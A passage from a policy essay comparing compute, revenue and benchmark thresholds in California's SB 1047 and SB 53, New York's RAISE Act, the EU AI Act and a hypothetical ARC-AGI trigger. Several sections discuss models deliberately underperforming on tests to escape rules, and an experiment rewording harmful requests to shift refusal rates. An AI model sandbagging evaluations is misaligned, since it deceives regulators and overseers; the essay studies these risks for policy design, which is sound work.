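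The June proposal was also weak on fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of what the original might have taken. The committee compared this with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. A hundred long examples come to about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the training data. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety against so much further training by strangers. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener later added a permanent minimum, so that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations. This protected small developers but did not address the cheap modifications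 that had worried the committee.

The California Legislature passed the final version on 28 and 29 August. Developers of covered models would have had to secure them, prepare for a shutdown and publish a redacted safety protocol before training. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier version had used test results to help decide which models were covered. In the final version, compute and cost decided which developers had to test, and each developer could choose tests aimed at weapons or cyberattacks instead of general ability.

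### Newsom's veto and the case for regulating use

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He vetoed the bill on 29 September because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that excluded them could give the public a false sense of security.

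Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, is the kind of model he could have had in mind. It reads and writes DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which by the usual estimate took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the bill's threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for fear of misuse. The old benchmark clause would not have covered such a model either, because a model that reads only DNA cannot answer MMLU questions.

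The veto criticized the bill for focusing on large models, but Wiener had removed the only part of the definition that could have covered small general-purpose models. He dropped that clause in June to reassure small developers. Industry groups had argued that the bill was both too broad and too narrow, and removing the clause addressed the first complaint but made the second problem worse.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether anyone deployed a system in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A law based on use would put duties on the hospital that relies on a model for diagnosis, or on the company that supplies the diagnostic product, but would not regulate the same model when it drafts emails. Colorado had passed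 such a law in May 2024, covering AI that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home.

Regulating AI by how it is used has a clear advantage over regulating it by any measure of general ability, because inspectors can look at the task, the people affected and the error rate that matters to them. A small model that wrongly rejects loan applicants gets the same scrutiny as a large one, and nobody needs to decide whether either is close to AGI.

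Regulating AI by its use works much less well for the harms in SB 1047. People who want to build a biological weapon will not register their use as high-risk, and many will ask the same general chatbot that everyone else uses. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer deploys it. For these risks, the developer is often the only party that can act in time, by testing the model, guarding the weights or refusing certain requests. Newsom's argument about use therefore justifies separate laws for hiring and medicine better than it justifies vetoing a bill about mass casualties.

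His two objections also call for different remedies. A law should cover smaller models if they can be just as dangerous, and it should require less of large models if they mostly do harmless things. A use-based law addresses the second objection, but it covers a small, dangerous model only once somebody puts it to a regulated use.

### The turn to the developer

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to study how the state should proceed. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) compared thresholds based on the developer, the resources used in training, the properties of the model and its effects after release. The group considered training compute currently the most attractive measure of training resources but advised combining it with other measures. It was sceptical of generic measures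 of a developer's size, such as the number of employees, because a small company can build an influential model and a huge one may do little with AI.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, used size anyway, together with compute. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

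All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must not punish employees who report concerns about catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

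SB 53 appears to have the faults that Newsom found in SB 1047. It still misses small, specialised models and ignores where a system is used. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, a large company has to write some reports that it may already produce for its own purposes, so the state can justify a cruder trigger than it could for a ban.

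New York took a similar approach with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered certain models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also focus on developers.

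Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, made the general case for regulating large frontier companies rather than individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A developer can improve a finished model through further training, or by letting it reason for longer before it answers, so the compute used in one training run is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. Many of the risks also come from how the company behaves. Its security determines whether thieves can steal the weights, and its internal rules determine what staff may do with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Regulators supervise banks as institutions for comparable reasons, since checking each loan would not reveal whether the bank was sound.

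Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that the trigger could be a company's spending on AI research and development. Spending is a better choice than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. However capable its models became, SB 53 would not treat it as a large developer until its revenue reached the law's threshold. A spending test would probably include it from the start. However, accountants already calculate revenue, whereas companies could argue over which salaries and computers count as AI research.

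### When a small developer has a dangerous model

The obvious objection to all these laws is that they don't cover a small developer with a dangerous model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model rivalled leading American models on many benchmarks. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53. Nothing suggests that V3 was dangerous enough to justify strict rules, but a later model built as cheaply might be.

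Supporters of developer-based rules can answer that large companies usually develop new abilities first. Under the assumptions in the table above, a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2026 and $1.6 million in 2028. Rules for large companies could help others prepare during those years. For example, if a company's tests showed that its new model could find serious flaws in common software, programmers would have time to repair them before small developers had similar models. This works only if the company reports what it finds and somebody acts on it, so incident reports and published risk assessments matter more than the size of fines.

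The delay could also be much shorter than two years. Someone who steals or distils a frontier model does not have to wait for training to become cheaper, and a specialised model such as Evo 2 may never have had a larger general-purpose predecessor that regulators could have learned from. A state worried about these cases could keep the heavy duties for large companies and require every other developer only to notify the authorities if its model reached a set threshold on a dangerous-capability test. Notification would be a small burden for a small developer, but someone would still have to run the test, and developers who expected their model to reach the threshold would have a reason not to run it.

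## The EU AI Act: training compute first, benchmarks second

The European Union's AI Act can cover the small developers that California's law leaves out. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes under its stricter rules, whatever its developer earns. The European Commission, which enforces those rules, can also apply them to a model below that threshold. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For now, training compute determines which models face the stricter rules in most cases. Benchmarks help decide the exceptions, and benchmark cut-offs may be added later.

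### How a model comes under the stricter rules

A model must first count as general-purpose, meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

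The stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* lets regulators judge this with "indicators and benchmarks", but it names no benchmark and sets no score. It does set a compute threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

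The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model will pass that figure. With the notice, the developer can send arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says one possible argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model passes the figure, and they end if the Commission accepts the arguments and tells the developer so. The developer carries the burden of proof, so a short-staffed regulator doesn't have to establish anything about a model before the duties begin.

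The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and other evaluation results, and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give new reasons.

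artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55* sets out four duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Developers of open models lose the exemptions from paperwork that they would otherwise enjoy.

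Developers can train and release a model above the threshold without a licence, although the Commission has a separate power to make them restrict or withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine them. A developer whose model is wrongly caught has to do some testing, security work and paperwork, so the EU can accept a cruder trigger than a ban would need.

### The case for compute as a first filter

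In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the best tool for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's size and the amount of data. Outsiders can check it too. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so 10^25 FLOP would take 5,300 of these chips at least ten weeks. A cloud company that rents out that many chips can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design.

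Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer that wants to stay under a benchmark cut-off might lower its model's score on that test while leaving the model almost as capable. Cutting training compute generally produces a weaker model, and probably a less dangerous one.

Heim and Koessler describe the loose link between compute and risk as a chain. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss (its error in predicting the training data or similar text), lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. As an invented example, suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors. Compute and risk would then have a correlation of 0.8^3, or about 0.51. A benchmark that had a correlation of 0.9 with ability would skip the first two links, so its correlation with risk would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In principle, then, a benchmark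 can be the better proxy, but only while developers have no reason to influence the score.

Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide whom to examine, and the results to decide what a developer must do. They think the AI Act mostly fits this plan. Its duty to reduce risks could go too far if every model above the compute threshold needed the same safeguards, but the codes of practice that spell out the duties can vary the safeguards with the test results.

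Even when the measure is compute, people disagree about which operations to count. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes all the compute used to improve a model before release, from the first training run to fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. They reasoned that fine-tuning generally added only about 1% more compute, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a huge burden.

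That advice is now outdated. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. A developer that split its compute the same way could use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for each stage. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, but a rule that counted only pre-training would miss the model.

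### Where the count goes wrong

Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit laboratory, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual estimate. Two years later, Qwen3-4B took less than a quarter of that and scored higher on MMLU.

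Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter, not to rank models precisely. They add that better training methods reduce the compute needed only gradually, which leaves time to adjust the threshold. Their reply works well for gradual improvements but less well for techniques that let a developer gain a lot of ability at once.

One such technique is reasoning at run time, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, solved 39.2% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. In January 2025 the company released R1, which it had trained from the same base model to reason in this way. R1 solved 79.8%, slightly more than OpenAI's o1, one of the most advanced models of its day. Nothing suggests that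 R1 was dangerous, but it apparently stayed below the threshold that is supposed to identify the most advanced models.

Distillation widens the gap. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and the model then solved 72.6% of the same problems. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the fine-tuning took roughly 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The recital counts the compute used to generate such examples but does not mention the far larger amount used to train the model that generated them.

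Whoever fine-tunes the model will usually be exempt as well. The European Commission interprets the Act as placing a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This spares thousands of hobbyists and small companies, as critics of the 2023 licensing proposal would have wanted, but it also exempts nearly every cheap way of making a model more capable.

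Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25. They suggest that regulators could lower the threshold by about a factor of ten as a safety margin. They also expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations. R1 isn't clear evidence against this, because mathematics suits the technique unusually well and one competition is a poor measure of general ability.

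The AI Act has no lower compute threshold for specialised biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, the DNA model that fell far below California's threshold, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the model's release. The Commission probably could not designate Evo 2 under the AI Act either, because a model that only processes and generates DNA sequences is hardly general-purpose.

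Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold for biological models makes sense. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with compute in biology, where data quality seems to matter more. Specialised tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories. Testing what a model can do, or controlling the most dangerous data, would suit this field better.

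### Should the line rise or fall?

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of changes that might call for this. It does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold, and there are good arguments for both.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the compute threshold should rise as those models advance. Heim and Koessler read the definition this way because they think lawmakers who meant the leading models of a particular year would have named the year. California's drafters did this by writing "in 2024" into their benchmark clause. The European Commission, in a set of questions and answers, also refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". If the aim were instead to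 catch every model above a certain level of ability, the threshold should fall as training methods improve.

The next table compares the two aims under two assumptions: better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, as in the earlier examples, and the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, the rate Heim and Koessler report for the period since 2010.

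| Aim | Threshold in 2024 (FLOP) | In 2026 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the number fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Keep catching the same level of ability | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Keep the same distance from the largest runs | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

By 2028, the last two lines differ by a factor of about 4,000. The lower one would cover a model trained with as much compute as Qwen3-4B, and the higher one might cover only a few companies.

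A rising threshold makes sense if the main worry is unknown abilities, because the newest models are the most likely to have them and officials can study a handful of models properly. Larsen placed his cut-off just above Llama 2 because strict duties achieve little once people can download equally capable models, and the same reasoning applies here.

A model does not become safer when a rival releases a better one, which is a weakness of any threshold that rises with the frontier. If a model in 2026 gives real help to someone making a pathogen, a new model with the same ability in 2028 would be just as helpful, but it could fall far enough behind the leaders to escape the stricter rules. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society doesn't adapt fast enough. A relative threshold also makes a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do,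 which the developer can't learn from testing its own model.

The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which was still the figure in the text of the Act on 27 July 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model on the other criteria.

If the EU leaves its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the law will cover more models every year. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had reported crossing the threshold, and estimates suggested several more. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 worldwide. It also projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold California adopted, by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or nearly 60 new ones a year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover even more.

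The cost of reaching the threshold is also falling. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming optimistic chip rental prices and excluding staff and failed experiments. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as they report for AI chips, the price will be under $2 million by 2028. The evaluations and security work may be a serious expense for a company that can barely afford such a run. The right to rebut the presumption and the evidence that the Commission accepts therefore matter more each year.

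### What benchmarks could add

Under Recital 111, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and Article 51 lets the Commission add them without a new law. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published outside research on how to use benchmarks this way in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One study proposes combining many benchmark results into a simpler measure of capability. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combinations of scores on which models differ most. The Commission could then see how close a model is to the leading models.

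A composite of this kind would have identified some of the models that a compute threshold misses, and it is less affected by the faults of any one test. But someone still has to decide how close to the leading models' scores a model must come. A relative cut-off would also need difficult tests that are replaced regularly, because even a small model can score as well as the leaders on a saturated one.

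A developer that wants to rebut the presumption can also use benchmark results as evidence. Its model may have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and still score far below the leaders, perhaps because the training went badly. The Commission should accept such evidence, since otherwise the compute rule would cover a model that clearly lacks the capabilities it is meant to catch. However, this gives the developer a reason to make its model underperform on purpose, so officials should not rely on the developer's own results alone.

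The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for showing compliance, uses low scores in a similar way. A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for a particular risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on that risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, allowing for negligible error, and the developer must know of no difference that would make the new model riskier.

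California's first draft had a comparable exemption, which a biological model might have qualified for by scoring below a chatbot on general tests. The Code prevents this by requiring a separate comparison for each risk. The exemption therefore depends on the quality of the benchmarks for that risk, and for some of the worst risks, the most familiar benchmarks provide very little evidence.

### The risks that common benchmarks hardly touch

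In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well the benchmarks that developers commonly report cover the capabilities and tendencies in the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, a test of social bias (BBQ), and the newer Humanity's Last Exam. They listed 13 capabilities from the Code, such as offensive hacking, and 9 tendencies, such as making things up. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the items it tested. Its labels agreed well with experts' hand labels on a sample of 597 questions.

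The Code names four main systemic risks but does not link them to specific capabilities, so the researchers did so themselves. The table shows how many questions they matched to each risk and how many tested the ability most directly involved. The shares are upper limits, because one question can carry several labels.

| Systemic risk | Questions matched | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct ability |
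|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

The large figure for manipulation is misleading because most of it comes from factual questions, and the study counts a wrong answer to one as a sign that the model makes things up. Even the small figure for loss of control overstates the coverage. Of the 844 questions, 813 concern the model's alignment with human values, and most of those are exam questions about ethical theory. No question in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

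The study's percentages are less reliable than its findings of zero coverage. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 MMLU questions, but the test has only about 14,000. Their total matches the full MMLU download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions taken from other tests. About half of all the questions in the study therefore never count towards an MMLU score. Removing them would change the percentages considerably, but the zeros would stay at zero.

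The choice of benchmarks matters more. The researchers left out coding tests, which give some evidence of a model's ability to hack. They also left out SecureBio's biological tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Their findings show that regulators can't judge the risks the Code covers from the familiar public scores. The researchers acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, so the findings don't mean that nobody tests for these risks. They advise regulators to demand other evidence as well as the scores, such as attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards.

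The findings also have different implications for the two ways benchmarks might be used under the Act. The Commission needs a good measure of general ability to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and a test with no questions about hacking can contribute to that. Deciding whether a model is safe enough for lighter duties requires tests of the particular danger, and benchmarks have serious gaps in that area.

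### What a passed safety test proves

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) doubt that even a test aimed at the right danger would help. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply when a user words it differently, and no one can calculate how likely that is.

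To demonstrate the problem, the researchers took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a set of safety tests based on regulations and company policies. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing the surrounding instructions or details such as capitalization but not what it asked for. They gave every version to 11 open models, and another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

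A difference of that size could decide a legal case. If a law required a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the model's rate ranged from 78% to 98% depending on the wording, whoever chose the wording would decide whether it passed. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing many wordings and counting the worst result, but users would still find some that the testers had not tried. The experiment covered fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much the leading models' scores vary.

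Stanovsky and colleagues' criticism of the AI Act is partly misplaced because they cite the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. The final Act uses compute to decide which of those models need scrutiny, and that scrutiny must include adversarial testing as well as standard protocols.

Their argument is strongest against rules that reward a good safety result. If a model gives dangerous help in a test, it is capable of doing so, but a refusal shows only that the testers did not find the right approach. Similarly, a high score on a capability test is decent evidence of ability if the model has not seen the questions, while a low score may reflect poor testing or sandbagging. Adding duties after a high score is therefore safer than removing them after a low one. The EU's compute presumption only adds duties. The right to rebut it and the Code's exemption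 for similar models both remove them, so independent testing is more important for these two provisions than for the presumption itself.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating applications instead, in two tiers. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions would require a human expert to stay involved and auditors to check what the system did in practice rather than how it scored beforehand. Lower-risk uses such as summarising text or generating images would need only clear warnings. Officials could sort applications into the tiers without following the technical details of each new model.

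Auditing real results would suit a hospital, which can correct its procedures as it finds mistakes. Like the regulation of use that Newsom argued for, it would do little about deliberate attacks. The AI Act already has separate rules for high-risk uses, including human oversight. Replacing its rules for general-purpose models with more rules on use would leave developers with no duty to look for dangerous abilities before release.

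## ARC-AGI: what a law tied to a test named after AGI would have caught

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle tests that measure how well people and AI systems solve unfamiliar problems. No known law uses it as a trigger, but its name makes it an obvious candidate. Suppose a law had required developers to halt any system that scored above the human average. The public scores of leading models show roughly which systems that law would have stopped, and when.

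### The puzzles and their purpose

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a system can become very good at one task through practice alone. His test therefore needed problems that nobody could practise and that required almost no knowledge of the world.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the first grid contains coloured shapes and a rectangular frame with holes. The second grid shows only the framed area, with each shape resized and placed in the hole that matches it.

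In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. That December, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that passing "does not equate to achieving AGI". He called the test a research tool for directing attention to problems that AI cannot yet solve. He thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On that view, a regulator can learn more from a low score than a high one, because failing puzzles most people can solve shows that a system lacks something people have, and a system that passes may still lack something else.

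### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

To apply the imagined statute, a regulator would first need the human average. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people recruited online on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. Within three attempts, they solved 76.2% of the easier public set and 64.2% of the harder one. On the first attempt, they solved 47.8% of the harder set. The cheaper o3 run scored half a point below the 76.2% figure and well above the 64.2% one. Because that run was scored on only 100 puzzles, chance alone could have moved its score by about eight points either way.

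A halt would have stopped o3, which adapted to new puzzles far better than any earlier language model. Even with the larger budget, o3 also failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, and it later estimated that o3 cost $26 a puzzle on the smaller budget and $4,560 on the larger one. The puzzles contain nothing about weapons or hacking, so the score was not direct evidence of danger.

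OpenAI never sold that preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version and scored 53% at its medium setting. A law that applied only at release would have allowed that version, but one that applied during development would have halted the preview, and perhaps the work on reasoning that led to later models.

### A tiny network with a good score

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than most language models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has less than 0.01% of their parameters and cannot hold a conversation.

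A cut-off at the human average would not have caught the Tiny Recursive Model. A lower one could have, if lawmakers had added a safety margin as Larsen did when he set his MMLU threshold well before the point of catastrophe. A cut-off of 40% would have halted this puzzle solver while sparing o3-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model that scored 34.5%. None of the training-compute thresholds in the laws discussed so far would have caught the Tiny Recursive Model, because it used far too little compute.

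Even a legal threshold set at the human average would have caught some low-compute systems. By the end of 2024, a combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's public competition could score 81% on the private puzzles. The design of the test's first version partly explains this. Chollet and colleagues report that teams in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible rules. They designed ARC-AGI-2 to try to prevent that method from working.

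### ARC-AGI-2 and systems built on other companies' models

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles combined several rules or made each step depend on the one before. In tests, 407 people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by puzzle. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% that May, and the researchers regard any score below 5% as noise.

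Scores then rose quickly. IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% in December 2025. The blogger Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% by July 2026. The imagined halt would therefore have taken effect in the first half of 2026, and the first system it applied to might not have come from a large laboratory.

In February 2026 Johan Land, working as an individual, took the lead on ARC-AGI-2 with a system that combined models trained by other companies. It scored about 73%, which is above the human average when scored by grid and below it when scored by puzzle. The start-up Poetiq had done something similar in December 2025, reaching 54% with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

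A statute that requires a system to be halted doesn't settle who must act in such a case. If it binds Land, anyone else with access to the same models can build a similar system the next day. If it binds the companies whose models he used, they must withdraw products because of what one customer did with them, even if every model scores below the cut-off on its own. The EU's test for people who modify a model doesn't help, because it is based on the compute used in the modification, and finished models can be combined without any training.

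A halt on the models themselves would have held back valuable products. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the commercial success of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the advances in reasoning that ARC-AGI-2 tracked. It also argues that these models reason well only in fields they know enough about and where answers can be checked exactly during training. Software and mathematics meet both conditions, but much other work does not.

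High scores on the first two versions may also overstate how well models handle new problems. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had not said so. ARC Prize infers that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, whether or not Google intended it. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass an automatic check.

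Under a halt law, developers would want lower scores instead of higher ones. A developer could leave puzzle data out of training and get a lower score without making the model worse at anything customers pay for. This would be hard to punish as sandbagging, because the score would reflect the model's full ability on the test.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the meaning of "human average"

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical successful human player, and the formula squares the ratio. If the human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the system takes 20, the system earns (10/20)², or 25%, for that level.

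ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. For the 25 public games, the results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. The hidden games used for the official scores are harder, so the average score on them is probably lower.

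If drafters copied the 100% figure into a statute, even a score of 99.9% would not trigger it. The rest of this thought experiment uses 48%, the closest available estimate of an average.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, or they mistook the game for a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. It would have been far above the threshold on ARC-AGI-2 but far below it on ARC-AGI-3, at a time when OpenAI credited it with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The first model clearly above 48% was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% when it launched on 3 September.

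Halting Astra would have stopped a model that can fill in forms, update records, build websites and fix software problems largely without supervision. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes a task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found at launch that Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

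### How the harness changed Astra's score

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for Astra, using the same model with a different harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

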